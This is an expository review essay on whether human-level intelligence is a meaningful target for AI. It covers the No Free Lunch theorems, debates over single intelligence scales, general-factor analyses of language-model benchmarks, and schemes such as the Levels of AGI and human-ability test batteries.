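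Hassabis made a stronger point, that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Designing aircraft is hard to fit into that range. If the range includes everything people have proved able to learn, the claim can't be wrong, but it no longer shows that people are narrow.

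### Counting what a brain can't learn

LeCun also put his argument into numbers in an interview some years earlier, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, whatever the eye sees reaches the brain as a pattern of a million ons and offs. A visual skill, such as recognizing a face, is then a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern.

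The number of possible rules grows very fast. Two fibres have 4 patterns, and because a rule can answer yes or no to each one, there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three fibres have 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 rules. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, so the number of rules is:

2^(2^1,000,000)

In the interview LeCun gave the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, which is only the number of patterns, so he greatly understated his case.

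The number of possible brains is much smaller. If 32 bits are enough to record the strength of each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, which allows at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. Each setting gives at most one rule for a particular question, so a brain can learn at most that many rules. The exponent here has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible rules has 301,030, so the share of rules that any brain could learn is almost exactly zero. Recording where each synapse leads as well would roughly double the smaller exponent, which would not change this conclusion.

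The calculation is correct, but it uses no fact about the brain except its size. Any machine that could be set to follow any possible rule would need at least one bit for each pattern, as a lookup table of all the answers does. The table below shows how large a picture made of black or white dots different amounts of storage could cover in this way.

| Storage | Bits | Most dots for which it could hold any rule |
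|---|---|---|
| Language model with a trillion 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 43 |
| Human brain, at 32 bits per synapse | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |
| One bit on every atom in the observable universe | about 10⁸⁰ | 265 |

A picture of 265 dots is about 16 dots by 16, smaller than most phone icons. LeCun is right that people are not general in this absolute sense, but no physical machine could be either. The argument therefore can't show that human level is too low a target, because it applies equally to any higher target.

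People also lose nothing by being unable to learn most of these rules. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so the shortest way to state one is to list its answers. Such a rule is useless, and nobody could supply enough examples to teach it.

LeCun would reply that a rule may only look patternless to us. He compares this with a gas, which people describe by its pressure and temperature, treating everything they don't know about the movement of its molecules as heat. That movement might have a strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. He may be right, but the counting gives no evidence for it. Yampolskiy's example of the retina is better evidence of a blind spot, because a program found a useful pattern that people had overlooked. It also shows that people can discover their blind spots by building machines that don't share them.

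LeCun's other example is stronger evidence than the count. He imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The signals would contain as much information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and points that are next to each other in the world would now arrive far apart in the brain. Nobody has done the experiment, but the reasoning is plausible. A simple neural network in which every unit receives every pixel would not have this problem, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Some machines could therefore learn a task that people probably couldn't. However, such a network usually needs more examples to learn from ordinary pictures, where neighbouring points are related.

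### No free lunch

All sides of this dispute refer to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s. Hassabis conceded that they force finite systems to specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues use them to argue that true generality is impossible.

Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner has an accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen examples, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers to some examples and has to guess the last two. The true answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no, and all four fit what the learner has seen. If the four possibilities are equally likely, any guess gets both answers right in one of them, one right in two and none right in one, an average of 50 per cent. The average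 is the same for any number of remaining examples and any method of learning.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods. Both test every method on held-out data, but one picks the best performer, as researchers normally do, and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. This also refutes Yampolskiy's claim that an AI could escape the theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, because a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself a learning algorithm and the theorems cover it too.

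All this depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely, which nobody believes about the real world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. The assumption makes it nearly certain that a problem will have no pattern. Mathematicians measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given string of data. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, and fewer than about one in a million have one even 21 bits shorter. Real data are full of regularities and can usually be compressed a great deal.

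Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner can do well across unrelated subjects. They took tables of data about things like flight delays and clicks on web pages, arranged the numbers into the shape of images, and gave them to networks designed to recognize pictures. The networks still learned to make good predictions, and the researchers proved a limit on their error on new examples. Language models, even untrained ones with random weights, also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. One kind of learner can do well in many fields if it can represent complicated rules but favors simple ones.

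Wolpert argues that an orderly world isn't enough to justify a method. A method does well when it suits the problems it is used on, and showing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't show that the method suits the likely ones. The reply is that scientists can observe the fit even if they can't prove it in advance, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues are such observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly appeals to experience, arguing that if the theorems ruled out general learning, they would also rule out what people evidently do.

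The theorems therefore don't rule out AGI, but they mean that "general" has to refer to some range of problems. For a machine on Earth, the natural range is the problems that arise in the regular, compressible world people also live in.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the word "general" and choosing another goal. They think a useful definition of the goal must be feasible, meaning that such a system is possible in theory; consistent, meaning that if the definition claims generality, the system it describes is general; and assessable, meaning that there is a clear way to measure progress.

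They find that most well-known definitions of AGI fail. They argue that definitions covering every computable task are not feasible, because a system with limited energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, in their view, because humans are not general, and they raise this objection to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AGI with a well-educated adult. They also reject the definition in OpenAI's charter, both because economically valuable work is only part of all possible work and because testers would need an endlessly growing list of tasks.

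The consistency objection is mostly about a name, since it would not apply to a laboratory that said it was aiming for "human-level AI". LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes, has been willing to speak of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but not to call it general. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that the words matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe that people are general may settle for imitating them, which would be far too modest.

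Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, which they think is easier to assess than a checklist of skills it already has. They suggest reaching it through learning from unlabelled data and world models like LeCun's.

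Measuring how fast a machine learns is an improvement if flexibility matters more than stored knowledge. But it doesn't avoid the problem of the endless list, because a tester still has to decide which new tasks the machine should learn. The definition limits these to tasks with "utility", which the paper doesn't define. It also still relies on human ability, though as a minimum rather than the target, since SAI has to exceed people at everything they do.

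The argument for specialization has a similar weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, whose architecture and training DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They add that training a single model on competing tasks can make it worse at each. But language models have passed human performance on advanced mathematics without being built only for mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues account for such cases by saying that a broad system can match a specialist if it develops specialized parts. Broad systems may well work this way, as people do. But if a single system can contain all the specialists it needs, the benefits of specialization are not a reason to avoid building a broad system.

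### Which human?

Calling a machine "human-level" leaves open which human it is being compared with. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this a formal objection. People differ as individuals, and also in culture, upbringing, schooling and the tools they have. Nobody has set a standard for which tasks to test, how to combine abilities into one level, or how much time and equipment to allow. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition in a theory.

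*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that many descriptions of AGI assume it must be a polymath, although not all people are. Nils Nilsson's employment test has the same problem.

In Majumdar's framework, anyone who claims that a machine is generally able must specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the machine may use. The overall score is the average over the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine scores 0.9 on paperwork and 0.2 on housework, while a person scores 0.6 and 0.9. If four tasks in five are paperwork, the machine averages 0.76 and the person 0.66. If half are paperwork, the machine averages 0.55 and the person 0.75. The same machine can therefore be above or below human level, depending on the mix of tasks.

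This is a good objection to using "human-level" without further explanation, but a tester can still compare machines with people by naming a group, such as working accountants with their usual software, and the tasks they do in a typical week. The choice of group and tasks will reflect what the tester thinks important. Every measure of ability involves such a choice, including Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, the speed of learning useful skills.

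### The Turing Trap

The arguments so far concern whether human-level intelligence is a coherent goal. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it could be reached but that aiming for it is a mistake. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over a worker's tasks, from augmentation, in which it lets the worker do something new. He calls machines "human-like" if they match human abilities, regardless of how they work inside.

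Brynjolfsson's main worry is bargaining power. As long as a business needs what its employees know, they can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. Once a machine can do the same work, they lose that power to whoever owns the machine. Those in control of a fully automated economy could still share its wealth with everyone, but most people would depend on their goodwill and could not stop them from changing the arrangement. Brynjolfsson calls this state the Turing Trap, after Turing's imitation game.

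He also thinks that copying people creates less value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep and making pots to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still no modern medicine, because nobody would have invented anything new. By his figures, 60 per cent of workers in the early 2020s had jobs that did not exist in 1940.

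Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, managers and governments nevertheless all favour automation. A researcher who copies a human ability knows in advance that the task is possible, and a manager can replace one step of a process without redesigning the rest. Tax law also encourages automation. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, so a firm that made the same profit without employees would generate much less tax revenue.

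Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, doubts that the distinction between augmentation and automation can support this argument. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and whether the warehouse machines help the workers or the reverse. A nineteenth-century knitting frame also augmented its operator while putting other knitters out of work. Gonçalves blames the way the economy distributes the gains from automation, and thinks it unfair to blame the Turing test, which dates from 1950.

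Gonçalves is probably right that firms would try to save on wages even if researchers had never taken people as their model, which weakens the case that changing the goal would avoid the trap. But Brynjolfsson's account of bargaining power doesn't depend on the goal, and it also counts against some of the alternatives. A machine that met the definition of SAI could learn to do any human job better than the person doing it, so workers would be at least as easy to replace as under the human-level goal that SAI is meant to improve on.

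### Against a single goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to organizing the field around any version of AGI. They describe six "traps" that they think the term makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail, so any result seems to support the claim.
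- Choices about what is valuable pass for purely technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers take up.
- Researchers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for.
- The people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have no part in setting the goals.

The most useful argument here is that, in experiments, almost any benchmark score can look like evidence of a "world model" or "understanding" if the researcher hasn't defined the term. The paper also finds at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling unfamiliar data and surprising observers.

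Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather have many specific goals, more varied approaches and a wider group of people choosing the goals. They warn against backing too few ideas, citing the decades when most researchers neglected neural networks. They would object to SAI for the same reason, since Goldfeder and colleagues offer it as a new guiding goal for the field.

They consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They accept that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, who divide AGI into levels, avoid some of the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the whole field, and they oppose having one. They also think the word carries so much hype that a careful definition would not control how others use it. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Greg Brockman announced an AGI era without defining AGI, which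 supports this last point.

It is less clear that the term causes the traps. Researchers also chase benchmark scores and overstate their results in branches of AI unrelated to AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the term makes these habits worse, without measuring by how much. Their fallback, that AI should support and benefit human beings, is also so broad that almost anyone could adopt it without changing what they do.

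### What can be said for the human goal

Those who defend human intelligence as the goal usually begin by pointing out that people are the only known example of very broad competence. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), the *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, assumes that people have general intelligence. It briefly describes the opposite view as coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". This doesn't refute LeCun, but it is a reasonable way to use the word "general", since people call a doctor a general practitioner even though there are diseases she can't treat.

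The human example also shows that such breadth is physically possible, which nobody can know in advance about SAI or any other superhuman goal. Brynjolfsson grants this advantage even while he warns about the goal. But the example shows only that one combination of abilities can exist. According to Johnson, who summarized the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues regard many features of human thought as inessential to general intelligence. Someone still has to decide which human abilities belong in the target, because the human example alone does not settle that.

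Another defence is that people's jobs show what people want done. A random computable task has no value to anyone, so a goal that ignored human wants would be useless. Goldfeder and colleagues concede this when they restrict SAI to tasks with utility. This is a good reason to choose tasks according to human needs, but it doesn't justify stopping at human performance, since people also want things that nobody can do unaided, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A list of present jobs also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet, as Brynjolfsson's story of Daedalus illustrates.

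The remaining defence treats human level as a warning point. A machine that could do everything people do could also do the work of its supervisors, and it would end the dependence on human workers that Brynjolfsson thinks protects them. Someone who thinks reaching human level would be a disaster has as much reason to measure the distance to it as someone who wants to get there. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues' levels could serve this purpose if regulators tied each level to particular risks.

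A single warning point could come too late, however. Yampolskiy notes that a machine can be dangerous without being general if it is better than people in a few strategic areas. Today's models are uneven, so a system might be far better than people at breaking into computers and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Comparing systems with people would give a useful warning only if testers did it separately for each dangerous ability.

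## Can minds be ranked on one scale from animal to child to adult?

Calling a machine "human-level" suggests a scale that includes humans, which most people imagine as a line running from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a child, an ordinary adult and a genius. A machine would move along this line as it improved. If minds do fall on such a line, it makes sense to say that a machine has the mind of a six-year-old. Otherwise, "human-level" can describe how well a machine does particular tasks, but not its overall rank.

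### The line and its spacing

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, describes two scales of intelligence that he draws in lectures. The first is the everyday scale, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The second is much longer, and the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit close together near its left end. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures, perhaps with minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

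The spacing affects how much warning people would get. If human minds take up only a short stretch of the scale, a steadily improving machine will take a long time to reach the level of the least able person but will pass the most able one soon afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought it would take longer to build a machine with the general ability of a village idiot than to improve that machine until it was far smarter than anyone. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which he describes a machine that first reaches the human baseline, then equals the combined intellect of all humanity, and later far exceeds it.

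Yudkowsky describes academics who seem to space the line differently, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average person and the professor at even intervals and Einstein furthest to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him in 2006 that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". If that spacing is right, a machine could match ordinary people and still be a long way from matching Einstein.

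The two sides can agree on the order of minds and still have no way to settle how far apart those minds are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring distance requires a scale on which every step is the same size, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that nobody has one for AI capability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Lewis points out that IQ has the same problem, since going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

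Yudkowsky avoids some of this by measuring distance in brain design, but a small change in design might make a large difference to what a brain can do. He lists the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum as structures that Einstein and the village idiot share. Chimpanzees also have all three, so the list doesn't show that the two men are closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee.

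### The case against any single line

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the order as well as the spacing. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) compares the line with the old "ladder" of evolution, on which fish lead up to reptiles, then mammals, then people. Biologists no longer think this way. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors that reproduced, so cockroaches are as evolved as humans. Kelly challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. He knows of no scientific evidence for such an order. Some animals also outdo people at particular things, and a squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns.

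Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also thinks engineering trade-offs will prevent any one machine from doing everything better than people do.

His animal examples are a good argument against a complete ranking, but his conclusion goes too far. To rank two minds with different strengths, someone has to decide how much each strength counts. But a mind that is better than another at everything ranks higher however those strengths are weighted. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which doesn't require a single scale. Whether trade-offs rule out such a machine is a separate question, much the same as the one Goldfeder and colleagues raise about specialization.

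Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make a more careful argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. To express this as one number, someone has to sort all possible goals and environments into types and weight them, as in Majumdar's framework.
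3. There is no uniquely correct way to do this. One reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one might give a very different result.
4. Taking the weights from human abilities doesn't solve the problem. It favours whatever our species happens to do well, and it gives no reason why apes shouldn't be the standard instead.
5. A single underlying capacity that explained performance on all kinds of task would help, because testers could try to measure that. But it is doubtful that one exists. Seeing shapes in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence, and nothing obvious unites them.
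6. Any single scale of intelligence is therefore an artificial composite, and people could construct it in many other ways.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that AI is unlike us. They expect AI systems to go on combining superhuman and subhuman abilities without passing through a stage of being humanlike overall. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. Programs that label pictures, for example, can go badly wrong when someone alters a picture in a way that people can't see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to us. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a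 machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

The third step, choosing how to weight the tasks, is the most important, but its effect on the ranking depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If a system that is good at one task is nearly always good at the others, most weightings will give a similar ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this when they say that a single scale loses information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers can measure those correlations in language models.

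### One factor in language models' scores

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Goertzel liked the connection between *g* and the name "artificial general intelligence".

A common way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and a program finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between the models. This sum is the first component. The second component is the sum that captures most of what is left. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

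(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

With five tests, the share is 20 per cent if the correlations between them are all 0, 60 per cent if they are all 0.5, and 100 per cent if they are all 1.

Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They removed near-copies from 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard, which left 591 models. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people.

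Later studies used other models and tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tasks, including operating a computer and understanding video. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had complete scores for only a few models but tracked the pattern over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks.

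| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of first factor | What the second factor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About half | Good at agent tasks, weak at vision and mathematics |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% | School arithmetic and short programs at one end, hard mathematics and science at the other |
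| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% | None found |
| Typical studies of people | People | Many kinds | 40–50% | Several smaller factors, such as memory and visual processing |

Epoch's analyst was puzzled by the second factor in the data until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The factor was only about as large as random data might produce, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agents that write code.

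The first factor partly reflects when models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so comparing models released years apart pushes the correlations up, as Epoch AI warns. When Krakauer removed the average improvement with release date, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Using four tests, he also found that the share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

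The most thorough study is by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They analyzed answers from more than 4,000 models to individual questions in six benchmarks, accounting for the fact that many of these models are modified versions of a few originals. Of the structures they fitted to the answers, neither a single general factor nor a separate ability for each benchmark accounted for the data. They preferred a structure with a strong general factor, on which larger models score steadily higher, and a smaller factor for each benchmark.

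Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor instead of by their published scores. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1 per cent did. A single scale therefore gives a reasonable rough order for language models overall, but a poor one for the very best. Some training choices also help one ability while harming another. Methods that made models better at following instructions tended to go with worse results on a test of reasoning about stories.

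The tests a researcher chooses also affect the result. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the difficulty of test questions, cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in language models, whereas Ilić found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that leave out relevant abilities. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests included nothing spatial, which is why they called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI.

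### Why the common factor isn't a human or animal scale

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found one among dogs and another among orangutans. A dog that does well on one test tends to do well on others, but this doesn't show whether dogs are more or less intelligent than orangutans. For the same reason, the factor among language models can't show whether a model is more or less intelligent than a person.

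The causes may differ as well. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern from *g* as a real capacity that produces the pattern. Companies train their models on overlapping text, copy one another's methods and aim for good scores on the same well-known tests, and any of these practices could make scores rise together.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. The general factor in the scores would then largely measure how much a company had invested. Epoch counts Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

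Ranking people and models on one scale requires giving them the same tests, and the results don't always fit on one scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that its capability index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has no human baseline and no score that stands for AGI. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French research group, tried to add people to the index in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. It had to remove 8 of 38 benchmarks because their difficulty for people didn't match their difficulty for models. On the remaining technical benchmarks, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and subject experts in 2025, an order that is tidy partly because the group removed the tests that contradicted it.

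Haznitrama and colleagues found the same mismatch within single tests. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. Eleven people did well and lost points mostly by forgetting where they had looked. With a record of their moves, they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but they had trouble using it, and several scored close to zero on a harder version with pictures.

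Across all the tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the versions that people found harder. Both were leading models in late 2025, so today's models may resemble people more closely. But the same paper also reports a general factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, so models can share a strong general factor even when their pattern of difficulty is very different from that of people.

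### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's spacing implies that machines should pass through the human range quickly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has collected several records that can be used to check this for some tasks.

| Task | Start of the stretch | End of the stretch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 50 years |
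| Go | Beginner | Better than any person | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Only the last row looks much like Yudkowsky's line. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then three to match a trained one. Go programs took longer to cross the human range than to reach it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and thinks programs were better than beginners by 1987, but they needed 30 more years to beat the best player in the world. Eye disease fits the idea of a quick crossing even less well. According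 to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs started just below expert level and still took a decade to reach it.

Yudkowsky could answer that these records measure something else, because a Go champion differs from a beginner largely in years of practice, whereas his line is about differences between brains. The time a program takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast it is improving. For decades, engineers improved chess programs mostly by hand and on slow computers, whereas AlphaZero needed only about four hours of training. Still, the records show that the human range isn't always so narrow that a machine passes through it almost unnoticed.

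AI systems have recently crossed the human range faster than before, and in many subjects at once. They took about three years to go from the average person's level to the expert's, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's dates, and scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games rose steeply within 2026. But there is no comparable record for the animal part of the scale, because no one has timed a machine's progress from a mouse's general ability to a chimpanzee's.

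### Levels in current forecasts

Some of the people building these systems still forecast in terms of levels, but they define the levels by what a system can do. Shane Legg co-wrote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, that describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". He now distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do, from full AGI, which can also match the achievements of exceptional people. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

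Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something closer to Legg's full version, a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *"It's Soon"*, published in the Free Press Journal in October 2026, reported that he expected AGI within two to three years.

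The two forecasts put only a year or two between a machine that matches ordinary people and one that matches the most gifted, which is closer to Yudkowsky's spacing than to Hofstadter's. But both are guesses, made without a common measure. Legg's minimal AGI must have no serious gaps in ordinary thinking, whereas Hassabis's 1911 test requires one extraordinary feat. When systems can prove famous theorems and still make mistakes that few people would, one could pass Hassabis's test before it met Legg's lower standard.

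## What do benchmarks tied to human performance measure?

Shane Legg's forecast of minimal AGI compares a machine with ordinary people, so checking it requires testing both on the same things. Some researchers define performance levels by percentiles of skilled adults. Others list human mental abilities and test a machine on each, or measure how much experience a person and a machine need to learn something new. These methods compare the machine with different people, which is partly why they can lead to different conclusions about it.

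### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known scheme of levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They examined nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. One is that a definition should concern what a machine can do rather than how it does it, so a machine could qualify without thinking as people do. They allow that a machine may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge, but they don't make a body part of the definition. They therefore accept the target claim and treat the path and mechanism claims as open questions for engineers.

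The scheme rates a system's performance and separately records whether the system is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | A narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
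| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a machine's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. As with Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine that managed this would already be more versatile than any one person.

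Morris and colleagues criticise Legg's older definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". They specify the people but not the tasks, and they accept that clear ratings will require a standard set of tests. Their own ratings were rough judgements. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall, although they thought such models were Competent at short essays and simple programs. They placed Legg's definition of AGI at Competent, the level of the typical skilled adult, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso, the level of the top 1 per cent, so two people who both say "AGI" may mean very different levels of performance.

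According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to build the missing tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory and social cognition. Legg and Morris co-wrote the paper, but the reference group is now a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They take the same tests as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the machine beats on each faculty.

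Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people would fail this test. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed a normal curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, roughly the figure for mental tests in people, one person in 11 would be. A machine that passed would have more even abilities than most people in the comparison. Nobody can run the full comparison yet, because good tests of attention, learning and several other faculties don't exist.

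### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. The theory has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in the theory's 2009 version by Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest.

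Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
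| Speed | 3 | 3 |
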